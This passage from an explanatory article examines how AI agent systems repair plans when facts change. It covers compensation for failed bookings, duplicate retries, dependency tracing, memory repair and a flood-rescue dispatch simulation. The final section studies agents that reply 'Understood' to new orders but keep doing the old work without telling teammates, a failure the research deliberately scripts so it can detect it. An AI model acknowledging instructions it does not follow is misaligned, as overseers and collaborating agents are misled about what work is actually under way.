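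In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. An ordinary agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in all three runs, even with instructions on how to recover. With RAC, it succeeded in two. But with GPT-5.4, the agent failed all three runs even when it used RAC, so a reliable log is not enough by itself.

RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. This is dangerous, because the actions with no compensation include the irreversible ones. Retrying can also cause trouble, because a call that timed out may already have taken effect (*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, 2026). If a request for an ambulance times out and the software sends it again, two ambulances may come. The software should record the result as unknown and check whether the first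 request went through before it retries.

### Finding everything that relied on the old fact

A saga can repair only the commitments the software can trace. The survey *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in agents with lasting memory, partly because most systems don't record which decisions a stored fact has influenced.

In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) tested whether a model could work out these links from what an agent had read while planning. The agents made plans for 120 simulated workflows, such as choosing suppliers and scheduling jobs. The facts then changed four times. After each change, the software used the links to select which parts of the plan to review. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right.

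| How the software updated the plan | Correct plans, GPT-6 Luna | Correct plans, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed everything | 99.4% | 100% |
| Followed links found by the model | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Followed a complete set of links | 98.0% | 100% |

The links were incomplete because an agent reads only what it needs for its first plan. If supplier A can deliver on time, the agent may never look at suppliers B and C. When A later drops out, the record has no links to B or C. Sol read fewer of the relevant records than Luna, which is probably why its links were less complete.

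Missing links did far more damage than false ones. In a smaller test with 30 workflows, removing about 30% of the links left no correct plans. Following only direct links, which in the rescue example would find the boat but not the berth or the ambulance, left 9.2% of plans correct. Adding false links did not reduce accuracy, but the software had to review about nine decisions per change instead of five or six.

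When the model also got a list of all available records, without their contents, Sol's plans were correct every time in 60 new workflows, and Luna's were correct 84.8% of the time. Even for Sol, following links cost just 4% less than recomputing everything, so it may be simplest to start again when plans exist only in software. But when vehicles are already moving, starting again could mean recalling ambulances that are going to the right place.

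A more cautious approach is to withdraw everything that might be affected, then put back whatever still has support. The Delete and Rederive algorithm does this in databases, and *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) does something similar with agents' memories. But *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to avoid withdrawing too much. It keeps a conclusion that relied on a faulty memory if an unaffected source also supports it.

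In 150 test cases, this method corrected the agent's answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also used 41.8% fewer model calls. However, the same mistake recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. One reason may be that the method keeps a conclusion if even one of its sources is unaffected, including when that source supports only part of the conclusion. For example, it would keep a travel plan with a destination and a budget if the unaffected source supported only the destination.

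### The Flood-SAR repair experiment

Chang tested sagas in Flood-SAR, the flood simulator, by comparing two kinds of repair. Local repair traced the commitments that relied on a changed fact and compensated for those. Under global repair, the dispatcher followed the old plan until something visibly failed, then replanned everything. Chang combined each kind of repair with two ways of refreshing information, one adaptive and one fixed at every 600 seconds, and ran 80 missions in each of the four conditions.

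| Refresh | Repair | Stale executions per mission | Left unrepaired | Repair work | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Global | 0.600 | 0.300 | 6.5 units | 125 s |
| Adaptive | Local | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.9 units | 70 s |
| Every 600 s | Global | 1.625 | 0.838 | 15.9 units | 391 s |
| Every 600 s | Local | 1.625 | 0.838 | 2.4 units | 285 s |

The type of repair did not affect the number of stale executions, as the proof requires. Adaptive refresh cut them from 1.625 to 0.600 per mission. Local repair saved an average of 9.56 units of work and 81 seconds compared with global repair, which replans everything, mainly because most of what global repair replaced had never relied on the changed fact.

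Chang had predicted that local repair would also leave fewer stale actions unrepaired, but the same share, about half, remained unrepaired in every condition. At least in this simulation, local repair therefore achieves the same result with fewer resources.

Ten of the 97 local repairs were incomplete when the mission ended. Seven had failed for technical reasons and three were too late. In 41 of the 58 missions that needed local repair, the software traced exactly the commitments that were affected. In 16 it included at least one that was unaffected, and in two it missed one that was affected. One mission had both errors.

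No repair can start until someone notices the problem, and the software detected only 83% to 89% of the sudden changes. Adaptive refresh prevented more stale actions than checking every 600 seconds, but it took almost three minutes longer to detect sudden changes, probably because it checked less often. It was therefore slower to discover changes that happened after an order went out.

Simulation suits this comparison because Chang could replay the same floods under each method and check every action against the true state of the river, which nobody can do with a real flood. But the missions and failures were artificial, so the experiment can't show how often repairs would fail in practice. A real crew might not hear the recall, or another dispatcher might give away the south dock's berth during the repair. Chang's proof that repair works assumes that nobody else changes the affected commitments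 in the meantime. Local repair will probably take less work in other settings too, as long as most commitments don't depend on the changed fact, but the figure of ten in 97 is much less likely to hold.

### Acknowledging a new plan without following it

Repairing a commitment also has to change what people and agents are doing. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents repairing a water network when their orders change to delivering bottled water. Agent A replies "Understood" but keeps working on the network and doesn't tell agent B. Agent B is offline and doesn't know about the new orders, so it keeps working on the network too.

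Their simulator records separately when an agent receives a notice, acknowledges it, adopts the new goal, passes the notice on and starts the new work. Three agents share nine tasks, and messages take one to three steps to arrive. The researchers first used simple scripts in place of language models and ran each script on the same 36 cases with a deadline of 18 steps.

| Script | Cases completed | Outdated work |
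|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the notice but does nothing else | 12 | 89 actions by agents that had received the notice |
| Adopts the new goal but tells nobody | 12 | 375 actions by agents that had not received it |

Both scripts completed only the 12 cases in which the goal never changed, but they need different fixes. The first has to act on the notice, while the second has to pass it on. Under the first script, agents acknowledged the notice and then continued the old work 24 times. Kim and colleagues wrote the scripts to fail in these ways, so the results show that the simulator can tell the failures apart. They don't measure how often real agents make these mistakes.

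A third script acknowledged the notice, adopted the goal and told the others before doing any work. It completed 24 cases, and 34 when the deadline was twice as long. A fourth, which passed the notice on before doing anything else, completed 35 within the original deadline.

The researchers also tried a small language model, Qwen3 4B. It could acknowledge a notice, adopt a goal or pass on a message when told to do only one of them. When told to do all three in order, it acknowledged the notice three times. It also failed when nothing changed, so its failures after a change are weak evidence of how it handles new plans.

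The model could complete the unchanged tasks when it had a list of its unfinished tasks and only sensible actions to choose from. Kim and colleagues then put it in a team with two scripted agents and changed the goal. It completed one of four cases, and none when they added a general reminder to coordinate. It completed all four when the software made it send the notice to both teammates before doing its own work.

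Four cases are too few to show how reliable this rule is, but one of them shows why it helped. Without the rule, the model sent its first message at step 8, one step earlier than with the rule, but only to one teammate. The other did not receive the new orders before the deadline. In the rescue example, the software would likewise have to track the boat, the dock and the ambulance separately. It would also need a new position from ambulance 5 to confirm that the driver who replied "OK" had stopped heading for the north dock.
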